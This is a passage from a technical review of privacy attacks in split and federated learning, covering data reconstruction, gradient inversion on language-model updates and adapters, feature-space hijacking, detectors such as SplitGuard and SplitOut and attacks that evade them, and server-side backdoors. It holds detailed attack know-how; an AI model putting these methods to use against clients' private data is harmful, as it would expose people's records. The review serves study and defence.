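The first term of each loss comes from the simple attack. The second term, the adversarial regularisation, grows when a discriminator can detect the imitation. It pushes the simulator towards activations like the client's and the decoder towards images that look real. The attack requires no private images, because the client sends the activations $z$ anyway.

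The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed images on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the last two columns, the coordinator did not know the client's architecture.

| Layers the client runs | SDAR | PCAT | SDAR, unknown architecture | PCAT, unknown architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0103 | 0.0257 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0143 | 0.0289 |
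| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0165 | 0.0433 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0258 | 0.0545 |

With 15 client layers, a typical pixel is off by about 0.15 under SDAR and 0.24 under PCAT. Most of the improvement comes from $d_1$. Removing only $d_1$ raised SDAR's error from 0.0212 to 0.0579, about the same as PCAT's. Removing only $d_2$ raised the error to 0.0234, and removing both raised it to 0.0607.

In their PCAT experiments, Gao and Zhang recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a network with up to 512 filters per layer and at most four convolutional layers on the client's side. ResNet-20 has only 16 to 64 filters per layer. A wider layer outputs more numbers about each image, and Zhu and colleagues found that SDAR, too, works better on wider networks. A narrow network with many client layers therefore gives some protection against PCAT's reconstructions, but much less against SDAR's.

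SDAR's coordinator began with as many images as the client, none of them private. Cutting its collection to 5% of the size of the client's raised the error only to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, removing ten classes from the coordinator's data raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. Extra classes in the coordinator's data are a problem for the attack, because the simulator cannot train on classes that the client's task lacks.

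In U-shaped split learning, Zhu and colleagues found that the coordinator's imitation of the client's last layers easily memorises the coordinator's examples, so they replaced some of the labels with random ones while training it. Their attack, SDAR, then inferred about 98% of the private CIFAR-10 labels at every cut they tried. PCAT did no better than guessing when the client ran the most layers.

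Zhu and colleagues conclude that none of the practical defences they tested is viable. This seems too harsh on the distance-correlation penalty that NoPeek uses. On CIFAR-100, a medium setting nearly doubled SDAR's error, from 0.0220 to 0.0414, and only lowered training accuracy from 96.32% to 94.31%. They judge the defence mainly by its strongest setting, which barely raised the error further but cut training accuracy to 74.57%. Even at that setting, the reconstructed images were recognisable.

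### FORA: public images and no labels

SDAR needs labelled examples of the client's task, while FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, needs only similar, unlabelled public images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* criticises PCAT for relying on part of the private training set. PCAT's main experiments do rely on it, but the criticism leaves out PCAT's tests on separate images.

FORA's coordinator trains a substitute client to produce activations like the real client's. It used 5,000 images from CINIC-10 against a client training on CIFAR-10, after removing any that overlapped, and 10,000 faces from FFHQ against a client training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The coordinator compares the two clients' activations using a discriminator like SDAR's $d_1$ and maximum mean discrepancy, which maps both sets of activations into a shared space and measures the distance between them.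 After training ends, the coordinator uses the substitute to train a reverse network, as in PCAT.

The attack does not use the coordinator's own layers, so a U-shaped split does not affect it. It also works when the coordinator's images lack whole categories. FORA could still reconstruct the client's images of animals when the coordinator had no animal images.

When the client ran two layers, FORA's reconstructions were closer to the original images than PCAT's, even though PCAT's coordinator had 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private faces. On structural similarity, where 1 means an identical image, FORA scored 0.830 on CIFAR-10 and 0.476 on the faces, against 0.642 and 0.316 for PCAT. With four client layers on CIFAR-10, both attacks failed, and FORA scored lower than PCAT (0.030 against 0.121).

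SDAR succeeded with far more client layers, perhaps because it also draws on what the coordinator's layers have learned. But the attacks were tested on different networks, and neither paper tests the other's attack.

When the coordinator's public face images came from CelebA itself, the score rose from 0.476 to 0.777. The same change on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference.

### mGAN-AI: generating one client's data

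GANs were used to attack federated learning before SDAR and FORA applied similar ideas to split learning. In an early attack, a dishonest client trained a GAN using the shared model. The client saw only the combined result of everyone's training, so it could generate typical examples of a class but could not target a particular person. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2019; first posted in 2018) moved the GAN to the coordinator, which sees each client's update separately. Server-side generative attacks on federated learning began with this attack, called mGAN-AI.

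In each round, the coordinator runs the normal protocol and privately does the following.

1. It resets a discriminator to $D \leftarrow w_t + u_t^v$, where $w_t$ is the shared model and $u_t^v$ is the victim's change in weights. The discriminator is thus a copy of the model as it stood after training on the victim's data, with extra outputs.
2. For every client, it searches for synthetic images that would have produced roughly the same update. These *representatives* stand in for the client's real data.
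3. It trains the discriminator to judge whether an image is real and whether it came from the victim or from another client. An auxiliary dataset supplies the real images, and the representatives supply the examples of each client. The discriminator can already recognise classes, because it inherits this ability from the shared model.
4. It trains a generator to make images that the discriminator accepts as real, as belonging to a chosen class and as coming from the victim.

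In the *passive* form, this is all that happens, so the coordinator complies exactly with the protocol.

In the *active* form, the coordinator isolates the victim by sending it a model that no other client trains. In the clinic example, clinic A returned a weight of 1.5 after the first round of FedAvg, and the correct new weight was 4.2. The coordinator would instead send A its own 1.5 back. After two more local steps A would return 1.875, and over later rounds its weight would approach 2, the average stay at that clinic. Only the victim's data trains this model, so the coordinator no longer needs representatives to separate the victim from the others.

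Wang and colleagues tested the passive attack on ten clients. In one test, they rotated only the victim's handwritten digits, and the generated digits were rotated too. In another, only the victim's photographs showed people wearing glasses. The generator produced clear faces with glasses for the two people in the victim's data and distorted faces for everyone else.

The quantitative evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues used the inception score, a general measure of the quality of generated images, and report 1.42 for the passive form, 1.61 for the active form and 1.55 for real images. Since the active attack's images scored higher than the real images they were meant to copy, the score evidently does not measure how closely an image matches the victim's data. The tests were also small, with only 100 images per client in the digit experiment.

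Isolating the victim slightly lowered the shared model's accuracy in Wang and colleagues' measurements, although they write that it has no negative effect on federated learning. The passive form of the attack did not lower accuracy.

### Gradient inversion: searching for data that fits an update

The search for representatives in step 2 is a form of *gradient inversion*, which the coordinator can also use on its own to recover actual records. It knows the weights it sent and the gradient $g^*$ that came back. It starts with a guess, often random noise, computes the gradient that this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients agree:

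$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_w L(x, y),\, g^*\big).$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two gradients, and $y$ is the label, which the coordinator can often work out separately. For images, attackers usually add a term that favours smooth pictures, as UnSplit does.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that this basic search has hardly changed since 2019. Early demonstrations recovered very accurate images, but often from simple networks or under idealised conditions. To test what is still possible against modern networks, Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker every advantage except altering the model or using a learned model of what images look like. In most tests, the client trained on a single image and took one step, and the coordinator knew the label.

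Many image networks normalise their internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch, and clients often return running averages of these statistics, which the coordinator can use to strengthen the attack. With the usual settings, a new running average is 90% the old value, which the coordinator sent out, and 10% the value from the client's batch. The coordinator can therefore calculate the batch's exact mean as $10\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\mu_{\text{old}}$ and search for images that match it.

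Even so, the attack mostly failed on five modern image classifiers at their normal resolution. Only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch made the result almost entirely noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors under normal training. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern configurations, even from a batch of one image.

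They found two reasons for these failures. In some networks, moving the guess towards the true image improved the match no more than moving it in a random direction, so the search had no useful direction to follow. In others, the direction towards the true image looked best, but the search still failed, probably because many different images produce nearly the same gradient.

Small design choices strongly affected whether the attack worked. In ResNet-18, an older network, it worked on batches of 16 small images when normalisation came before each convolution, but failed when normalisation came after.

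The conclusion is limited because Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting, judged success partly by eye, and excluded attacks that use learned knowledge of images, which can be considerably stronger. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

In a Swedish project, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national data protection authority concluded that gradient inversion could expose patient information from the shared weights, and the project did not continue. The patient records were tables, so tests of gradient inversion on images do not show whether the authority was too cautious.

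### Text is easier to recover

Results from 2026 show that updates from language models can reveal far more. A language model represents each word-piece, or *token*, as a list of $d$ numbers called an embedding. Let $Z$ be the matrix of a client's token representations at one layer, with one row per token. The model multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Q = ZW$, so the gradient for $W$ is

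$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the client's token representations. If the client trained on 20 tokens and $d$ is 1,000, all the columns lie in a subspace of at most 20 dimensions. The representations of the client's own tokens normally lie in that subspace, and the representation of a wrong token is very unlikely to. The coordinator can therefore test tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which is much easier than searching through all possible images.

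An earlier attack, DAGER, applies this test to one candidate at a time, and small errors in the gradient can make the test fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead gradually adjusts a guessed embedding until the representations it produces lie as close as possible to the revealed spaces in several layers, then picks the nearest real token. In models that read from left to right, the coordinator can recover a text one token at a time.

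TIGER's main target was Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, and the test texts were 16 tokens long. Reconstructions are scored out of 100 with ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens they share with the original, in any order. TIGER scored 98.8 with one text in the batch and 92.2 with eight. When the gradients carried a little random noise, DAGER's score fell to zero, while TIGER still scored 97.4 with one text and 83.9 with eight. EmbeddingGemma, a model that reads the whole text at once, was harder to attack. Without noise, TIGER scored 90.8 on it with one text and 60.3 with 16 texts.

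TIGER's coordinator must see each client's gradient separately and know how many texts the batch contains and how long each one is. The total number of tokens must also be smaller than $d$, because otherwise the gradient can fill the whole space and the coordinator can't use it to rule anything out. Kalikman and colleagues did not test secure aggregation or different ways of limiting the size of each gradient.

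Clients often train only *adapters*, small modules added to a language model whose other weights stay fixed. They then send far fewer numbers, which might seem safer. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, show that adapters can leak text almost perfectly. An adapter squeezes each representation through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. For one active neuron in that layer with weights $W_j$ and bias $b_j$, a single input $v$ gives

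$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}\, v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_j}{\partial L/\partial b_j}.$$

With several inputs, the ratio is a mixture of them, and the ratios from all the neurons together reveal the space in which the inputs lie. The attack, UTR, first uses an adapter placed directly after the embedding layer to find which tokens the client used. It then assembles these tokens into sentences, discards those that break rules of grammar or meaning, and checks the rest against the gradients of a second adapter.

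On Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, UTR scored 100 on all three datasets, even with 128 texts in a batch. It also scored 100 for pairs of neighbouring words, so the word order was also right. On GPT-2 Large, it scored zero on two of the three datasets once batches reached 64 texts.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the attack works less well on GPT-2 than on Qwen. The more convincing one is that the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the bottleneck has neurons, and Qwen's adapter has more neurons than GPT-2's. They also suggest that GPT-2's left-to-right processing may be responsible, but Qwen processes text the same way.

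The main experiments used a bottleneck half as wide as the model's representations, which favours the attacker; narrower bottlenecks leaked less. UTR also requires an adapter right after the embedding layer and does not directly apply to other ways of training a small part of a model, such as LoRA. Under those conditions, a batch of 128 texts gave no protection, whereas for Swin-T a batch of just two images did.

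### What a client could notice

Of these attacks, only the active form of mGAN-AI changes what a client receives. The targeted client could detect the change by comparing its weights with those another client received in the same round, but clients usually have no direct way to do this.

A victim might also notice on its own that its model never improves on kinds of data it does not hold. For example, if its images show only three digits and it has a few public images of the other seven, a model trained only on the victim's data will keep failing on those seven. A client must take part in many rounds to notice this. A phone that joins once cannot, though it is also a poor target for an attack that builds up over many rounds.

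With SDAR, FORA, passive mGAN-AI and passive gradient inversion, as with PCAT, the client receives the same messages whether or not there is an attack, so no check on them can work. For any test the client runs on those messages,

$$P[\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}] = P[\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}].$$

A test that raises a false alarm in 1% of honest runs will also raise an alarm in only 1% of attacked runs.

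Because the client knows its own data, it can still try gradient inversion on an update before sending it, or refuse an adapter that makes recovery easy. But this tests only for attacks it knows about, and the coordinator can keep an update for years. A client that tested a slightly noisy update with DAGER would have recovered nothing and sent it. A coordinator that saved that update could now try TIGER on it.

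## Steering a client's model through false gradients

A split-learning client cannot check the gradients it receives. The *feature-space hijacking attack* exploits this by training the client's model to behave like an encoder that the coordinator built and can already reverse. SDAR instead trains an imitation of the client's model.

### How hijacking works

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, gave the coordinator three networks and a collection of public examples $\tilde x$. A *pilot encoder* $e$ turns examples into activations of the same size as the client's. A decoder $r$ turns those activations back into examples. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that activations came from the pilot encoder and not from the client. During each training step, the coordinator lowers the first two of these losses itself and makes the client lower the third:

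$$L_{e,r} = \big\| r(e(\tilde x)) - \tilde x \big\|^2, \qquad L_D = \log\big(1 - D(e(\tilde x))\big) + \log D(f_c(x)), \qquad L_c = \log\big(1 - D(f_c(x))\big).$$

The hijacker returns $\partial L_c / \partial z$ instead of the gradient of the task loss. This false gradient has the expected form, but it trains the client's layers to produce activations that the discriminator classifies as the pilot encoder's. Once they do, the hijacker recovers the private inputs by applying its decoder to whatever the client sends, $\hat x = r(f_c(x))$.

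Suppose the pilot encoder triples a patient's severity score. The coordinator's public patients average 4 in severity, so the encoder's outputs average 12. Clinic A's patients also average 4, but its model starts with a weight of 1, so its activations average 4. The coordinator returns negative gradients, which raise A's weight, until A's activations also average 12. The weight is now 3, so the coordinator can divide any activation by 3 to get that patient's exact severity. If A's patients were sicker, averaging 6, the weight would settle at 2 and every estimate would be a third too low. A real discriminator compares much more than averages, but it also depends on the public data being similar to the clinic's.

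The coordinator needs no labels and does not have to know the task or the client's architecture. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, it accurately reconstructed images of handwritten digits and clothing within about 1,000 batches, characters from many alphabets within 2,000, and celebrity faces within 3,000. Running more layers on the client's side slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. PCAT, SDAR and FORA all did worse against deeper clients because they have to work out what the client's layers do, whereas a hijacking coordinator controls what those layers learn.

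Imperfect public data did little to weaken the attack. The attack on celebrity faces worked almost as well when the coordinator used a different collection of faces, which covered more ages and ethnicities. When the coordinator instead held the celebrity photographs and attacked the other collection, it reconstructed infants and black-and-white pictures, although the celebrity photographs included neither. Removing one digit from the public data usually raised the error on that digit only slightly, though 0 was the main exception.

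A coordinator can infer a single fact about each record by replacing the decoder with a simple classifier trained on labelled public examples. This version of the attack inferred gender from face images with over 90% accuracy and needed fewer batches than full reconstruction.

NoPeek's distance-correlation penalty stopped the attack on MNIST only when it was so strong that it would also prevent the network from learning its real task. Even at that strength, the coordinator could overcome the penalty by multiplying its own loss by 25.

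### What the client can know

Hijacking ruins the network the parties agreed to train, because $L_c$ does not use the labels and so the client's layers no longer learn their task. The coordinator can hide some of this damage by honestly training a second network in parallel.

In the basic form of split learning, the client does not see the loss and has to trust the coordinator's reports. A malicious coordinator can report poor results to keep the client training longer. In the U-shaped form, the client computes the loss itself, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that the coordinator can train a dummy network on the hijacked activations and pass that network's outputs to the client's last layers. The client then sees its loss fall, even though its first layers receive gradients only from the discriminator.

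The dummy network might be quite accurate. If the activations contain enough information for a decoder to rebuild an image, they probably contain enough for a classifier too. Fu, Ma and colleagues, in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (2023), trained a side model of this kind and report that it kept good accuracy. A hijacker could therefore hand over a working model at the end, so the client could not rely on poor accuracy to expose the attack.

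The client could train a small classifier on its own activations to see whether they still suit the task. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tried this against a coordinator that trained on random labels. On MNIST, the classifier reached 91.54% accuracy, against 92.13% after honest training. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did slightly better after the random-label training. These results make the test useless for detecting the attack. Checking is easier for clients in federated learning, because they hold the whole model and can measure its accuracy directly.

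To detect an attack, a split-learning client has to rely on its own labels, its choice of what to send, and the gradients it gets back.

### SplitGuard: sending wrong labels on purpose

A hijacking coordinator sends gradients that don't depend on the labels. SplitGuard checks for this by having the client occasionally send a batch with random labels. An honest coordinator's gradients do depend on the labels, so for these batches they should be larger than usual and point in a different direction.

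Let $F$ be the gradients from mislabelled batches and $R$ those from ordinary batches, which the client splits at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. With $\theta$ for the angle between the sums of two sets and $d$ for the difference in their average size, the client computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The client then converts $S$ into a score between 0 and 1. In Erdoğan and colleagues' tests, the average score settled close to 1 in honest training and stayed below 0.8 under hijacking, so they set the alarm at 0.9. The client ignores the gradients from mislabelled batches when it updates its own layers. The coordinator's layers do learn from the wrong labels, but the finished model's accuracy did not consistently fall.

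SplitGuard caught all 100 hijacked runs on each of four image datasets. Its weakness is that faster detection brings more false alarms. A fast rule that reacts to a single low score detected the attack while the attacker's reconstructions were still little more than noise, but it also raised an alarm in 90% of honest runs on CIFAR-100. A slower rule, which averages scores in groups of five and takes a majority vote, cut this to 11%, but the attack ran for more than half of the first pass through the data (an *epoch*) before the rule detected it. By then, the reconstructions on the simpler datasets were fairly accurate.

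Even an 11% false-alarm rate is high when several clients run the test. If ten clients ran it independently and any one of them could stop training, an honest coordinator would face at least one false alarm about 69% of the time.

Fu and colleagues developed SplitSpy, an attack that evades SplitGuard. The coordinator runs incoming activations through its honest side model and looks for records whose labels seem badly wrong. It returns honest gradients for those records and hijacking gradients for the rest. On all three datasets tested, SplitGuard's scores fell within the range for honest training, and the reconstructions were about as good as those from undetected hijacking.

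Erdoğan and colleagues had expected something like this, and suggested changing only a few labels in each batch or using U-shaped split learning so that the coordinator sees no labels. Fu and colleagues reply that the coordinator can infer the hidden labels, but the 97.5% accuracy they cite comes from an attack made after a full epoch of training, and SplitGuard usually reaches its decision before then.

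### The Gradients Scrutinizer: comparing classes

A detector that never interferes with training gives the coordinator nothing to look for. Fu and colleagues' *Gradients Scrutinizer* only examines the gradients that arrive. In honest training, two pictures of a 3 should receive more similar gradients than a 3 and an 8. The client measures this with the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way:

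$$G = \underset{y_i = y_j}{\operatorname{mean}}\, \cos(g_i, g_j) \;-\; \underset{y_i \neq y_j}{\operatorname{mean}}\, \cos(g_i, g_j).$$

Fu and colleagues' measurements support the claim that the gap between same-class and different-class gradient similarity is much smaller under hijacking than in honest training. They also offer a proof that the gap is zero on average because the hijacker's loss contains no labels, but this does not follow. The gradients still depend on the images, and pictures of the same digit look alike, so their gradients may be alike too. The detector also checks how much the two kinds of similarity overlap and how smoothly they change over time, since training against a discriminator tends to be unstable.

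The detector caught hijacking at batch 59, the earliest possible point, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions at that point had a structural similarity of 0.086 to the originals, compared with 0.701 when the attack ran unchecked. On MNIST, the figures were 0.020 and 0.752. Fu and colleagues show that honest runs stayed above the threshold but give no false-alarm rate, so the detector is hard to compare with the others. The detector became less reliable with batches of 16 and when some digits were much more common than others. It also needs classes to compare, so the three clinics, which predict a number of days, could not use it without modification.

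The detector caught SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade detection. Two of these made the discriminator's training depend on labels, and one switched between honest and hijacking gradients every ten batches. The fourth mixed the two kinds of gradient, giving the honest ones a weight of 80%. On MNIST and CelebA this mixture looked honest at first, but the honest gradients shrank as the model learned the task, and the hijacking gradients came to dominate. An attacker that kept adjusting the mixture to preserve the honest share would be a harder test.

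### SplitOut: looking for odd neighbours

Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, let the client find out for itself what honest gradients look like. Before the real training starts, the client trains the entire network alone on about 1% of its data, which took only seven to nine batches in their main tests. It saves the gradients and compares the coordinator's with them using the *local outlier factor*, a standard method for finding unusual data points:

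$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in N_k(p)} \frac{\rho(q)}{\rho(p)}.$$

Here $N_k(p)$ is the set of the $k$ saved gradients nearest to $p$, and $\rho$ measures how densely gradients are packed around a point. A value well above 1 means $p$ lies in a much emptier area than its neighbours. The client raises an alarm when most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

SplitOut works because honest gradients cluster tightly, while hijacking gradients scatter widely around them. It caught every hijacked run, usually at the tenth batch, and every run of the SplitSpy attack. When the coordinator averaged the hijacking loss with the honest one, it still caught 98% to 100% of runs.

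| | SplitGuard, fast rule | SplitGuard, voting rule | Gradients Scrutinizer | SplitOut, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking detected | 100% | 100% | On all four datasets | 100% |
| False alarms, MNIST | 1% | 0% | No rate given | 0% |
| False alarms, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 2% | No rate given | 2% |
| False alarms, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 11% | No rate given | 14% |
| Share of first epoch before alarm, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 70% | 8% | 1.3% |
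| Against SplitSpy | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |

Erdoğan and colleagues say that SplitOut's false alarms disappear when the client uses more data, but the false-alarm rate does not fall steadily. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 14% to 41% when the client used 10% of its data, and reached zero only at 50%.

The client also has to know or guess the coordinator's half of the network. With a stand-in network about half the size of the real one, SplitOut still caught every attack, but its false alarm rate was 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100, even when the client used 75% of its data for local training. A client that can do that much training alone has little need for the coordinator's computers, though it may still want to learn from other clients' data.

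### Attacks that start late

In nearly all of these tests, the attack began with the first batch. A coordinator could instead train honestly for an epoch or more and then start hijacking. Honest gradients change as the model improves, so SplitOut's saved gradients go out of date.

Erdoğan and colleagues tested an attack that began in the second epoch. SplitOut raised an alarm in every run, attacked or honest, when it used gradients saved from one epoch of local training on 1% of the data. With 50% of the data, it caught every attack without a false alarm, but with all of the data it caught only 78%. When clients instead trained locally for two epochs on 1% of the data and saved the gradients from the second, SplitOut caught 96% of attacks with no false alarms. This suggests that clients should keep their saved gradients up to date. According to Erdoğan and colleagues, SplitGuard and the Gradients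 Scrutinizer are also weak against late attacks.

A successful hijacking late in training could still expose the client's whole dataset within one more epoch, because each record passes through the client's layers once per epoch. The coordinator could then return to honest training and repair the model. However, hijacking cannot be as brief as five hostile rounds out of 500, because the coordinator needs many batches to steer the client's layers.

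Cihangiroglu and colleagues conclude that because clients can detect hijacking, passive reconstruction is now the main practical threat. This seems right where clients run a good detector. Hijacking also often gains the coordinator little over passive reconstruction. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, reconstructions from FORA, a passive attack in which the coordinator sends only honest gradients, were almost as good as those from hijacking. Hijacking remains attractive against clients that run many layers, where FORA performed poorly.

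### Planting a backdoor

A coordinator can also use false gradients to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an image classifier might work normally but label as a dog any picture with a small white square in the corner. A coordinator that keeps running its half of the network could return wrong answers without a backdoor, but it sees only activations, so it might not recognise the inputs it wants to misclassify. With a backdoor, an accomplice could cause a face-recognition system to make an error at any time by presenting the trigger.

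*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) describes two early backdoor attacks. In one, the coordinator trained a hidden surrogate client alongside the real one. In the other, it inserted a network that converted clean activations into poisoned ones. According to *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), both worked poorly.

Yu and colleagues had more success with hijacking. Erdoğan and colleagues explain that the coordinator trains a pilot encoder on public examples, both to perform the real classification task and to detect whether an image contains the trigger. It then uses a discriminator, as before, to steer the client's layers towards this encoder. The client's layers learn to mark triggered images in their activations, and the coordinator's layers can respond to the mark. Because the pilot encoder also learns the real task, the shared model stays accurate,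 which removes the main drawback of ordinary hijacking. But the gradients are still false, and SplitOut caught every run of this attack by about the tenth batch.

A later version, called SFI (Steal, Finetune and Implant), first trains the pilot encoder against the coordinator's real layers, much as PCAT does, then teaches it the trigger and finally steers the client. Liu and colleagues say this reduces the need for public data and gives the coordinator finer control. The steering comes last, so SFI may also benefit from the detectors' weakness to late attacks. (Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, list SFI among attacks by clients, but Shabbir and colleagues make clear that the attacker is the server.)

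The attacker in Dullahan is also the coordinator, but it sends no false gradients at all. It works in the U-shaped form and acts only after honest training has finished:

1. It trains an imitation client to match the activations it recorded, using public images numbering about a tenth of the training set.
2. It adds the trigger to those images and finds which 50 values in the imitation's activations change most.
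3. It groups the outputs of its own layers into clusters, one per class, and uses its public images to find the cluster for the class it wants.
4. It retrains its layers to send activations with the trigger's values to that cluster, while keeping their outputs for ordinary activations the same.

Across three networks and three image datasets, the trigger worked between 75.4% and 100% of the time, and accuracy on the real task never fell by more than 1.18 percentage points. The imitation client did not have to be very good. In one test, the network was only 55.48% accurate with the imitation client, compared with 81.30% with the real one. SplitGuard, the Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut cannot detect this attack, because every gradient they examine is genuine.

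## Sending weights that expose single records

A federated coordinator sends every selected client a full set of weights, so it can make the client's update reveal more by altering those weights, without sending false gradients. The client trains this *doctored model* as usual and returns a correctly computed update, which can contain exact copies of its records.

A large batch normally mixes the contributions of individual records to the update, but a doctored model keeps some of them separate. In many of these attacks, the coordinator can then recover a record by simple division instead of searching for data that would fit the update.

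### How a layer reveals its input

Each neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w_i$, sums the results and adds a bias $b_i$. A ReLU often follows, turning negative values into zero, so the output is $y_i = \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x + b_i)$. The neuron is active if its output is above zero. As in UTR, the attack on adapters, dividing an active neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the exact input for a single record, as long as the bias gradient is not zero. If the neuron is inactive, the record contributes zero to both gradients.

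With a batch, the client averages the gradients of all its records, and the division gives a weighted mix of them:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b_i} = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\partial L_j/\partial b_i}{\sum_k \partial L_k/\partial b_i}.$$

Suppose clinic A describes each patient by two numbers, severity and earlier visits. One patient, (4, 3), produces a bias gradient of −0.5 and weight gradients of (−2, −1.5). Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (4, 3). If a second patient, (2, 7), activates the same neuron with a bias gradient of −1.5, the weight gradients add up to (−5, −12) and the bias gradients to −2. The division then gives (2.5, 6), which matches neither patient.

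If only one record in a batch activates the neuron, the coordinator can recover that record however large the batch is. This sometimes happens even when the weights have not been doctored. Boenisch and colleagues tested networks with ordinary random weights and 1,000 neurons in a fully connected first layer, and could read between 6% and 26% of the records in a batch of 100 exactly, depending on the dataset. A coordinator that sends only correct messages can therefore extract some records from such a network, and doctored weights let it extract a larger share.

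### Binning

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) separates records by sorting them. Every neuron in the doctored layer computes the same quantity $h(x)$, such as the average brightness of an image, but each has its own threshold $c_l$. Neuron $l$ is active when $h(x) > c_l$. The coordinator spaces the thresholds so that a record is equally likely to fall into any of the $k$ intervals, or *bins*, between them.

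Suppose three patients have severities of 2, 5 and 9, and three neurons have thresholds of 1, 4 and 8. All three patients activate the first neuron, but only the last two activate the second. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the patient with a severity of 2. In general, if a record is alone in bin $l$,

$$x = \frac{\nabla_{w_l} L - \nabla_{w_{l+1}} L}{\nabla_{b_l} L - \nabla_{b_{l+1}} L}.$$

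The other records cancel only if each contributes equally to both neurons' gradients. Carletti and colleagues explain that the coordinator ensures this by giving the next layer uniform weights.

A given record is alone in its bin if the other $B-1$ records in the batch all fall elsewhere, which has a probability of

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{B-1}.$$

With a batch of 64 records and 128 bins, the coordinator can expect to recover about 39 records (61%) exactly. With 1,024 bins, it can expect to recover about 60 (94%).

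For a batch of 64 with 156 bins, this formula gives two thirds, while Fowl and colleagues estimate just over half. They treat every possible set of bin counts as equally likely. But if records fall into bins independently, evenly spread counts are more likely than crowded ones, so their estimate is too low.

When the batch is very large, the coordinator can try to recover just one record. It uses a single narrow bin that each record falls into with probability $p$. In a batch of $B$ records, exactly one falls into the bin with probability $Bp(1-p)^{B-1}$, which is highest when $p = 1/B$. For large batches, that maximum is about $1/e$, or 37%. Fowl and colleagues consider this "one-shot" version for a batch of 4,096 images.

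The coordinator needs to know only roughly how the measured quantity is distributed, and a small amount of similar data is enough for that. The architecture is a bigger obstacle. Image networks usually have fully connected layers only near the end, where the input is a set of abstract features and no longer the picture itself. Fowl and colleagues therefore insert a new layer at the front. At the usual ImageNet resolution, an image consists of about 150,000 numbers, so 156 bins would add about 23 million weights, roughly twice as many as the whole of ResNet-18. (Scale-MIA, a later attack, instead bins the features in existing layers and decodes them into images.)

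Wang and Li point out that if the client's own copy of the model lacks the inserted layer, standard software either reports an error or ignores the extra weights. This helps only clients that hold an independent copy. Fowl and colleagues consider an organisation that trains its own model through someone else's federated learning service and therefore chooses the architecture.

### Trap weights

The neurons in a binning layer all have the same weights, which is easy to notice. Boenisch and colleagues designed *trap weights* to look more like ordinary random ones. For each neuron, the coordinator fills a random half of the weights with negative values, and the other half with the same values made positive and multiplied by a factor $s$ slightly below 1.

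Inputs lie between 0 and 1, so for an evenly grey image the negative half of the weights outweighs the positive half and the neuron stays inactive. It activates only if the brighter pixels fall mostly on positive weights. Each neuron has a different random arrangement of weights, so different neurons tend to activate for different images.

The table shows the share of records that the coordinator recovered exactly from a batch of 100, using 1,000 neurons.

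| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 6% | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| Trap weights | 54% | 54% | 46% | 65% |
| Best value of $s$ | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The attack's success depends heavily on $s$. On ImageNet, a value of 0.98 left most neurons inactive, and the attack recovered only 5% of the images. A value of 0.995 made almost every neuron activate for several images, and the attack again recovered about 5%.

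The coordinator can find a good value using one batch of similar data. It can collect that data during the attack by sending ordinary random weights in the first round and keeping whatever leaks. Boenisch and colleagues found the same best values this way on the three image datasets. A different public dataset also works if it is similar enough. The value tuned on CIFAR-10 was also the best one for CIFAR-100, but on photographs of house numbers the attack recovered 26% of the images with that value and 40% with one tuned on those photographs.

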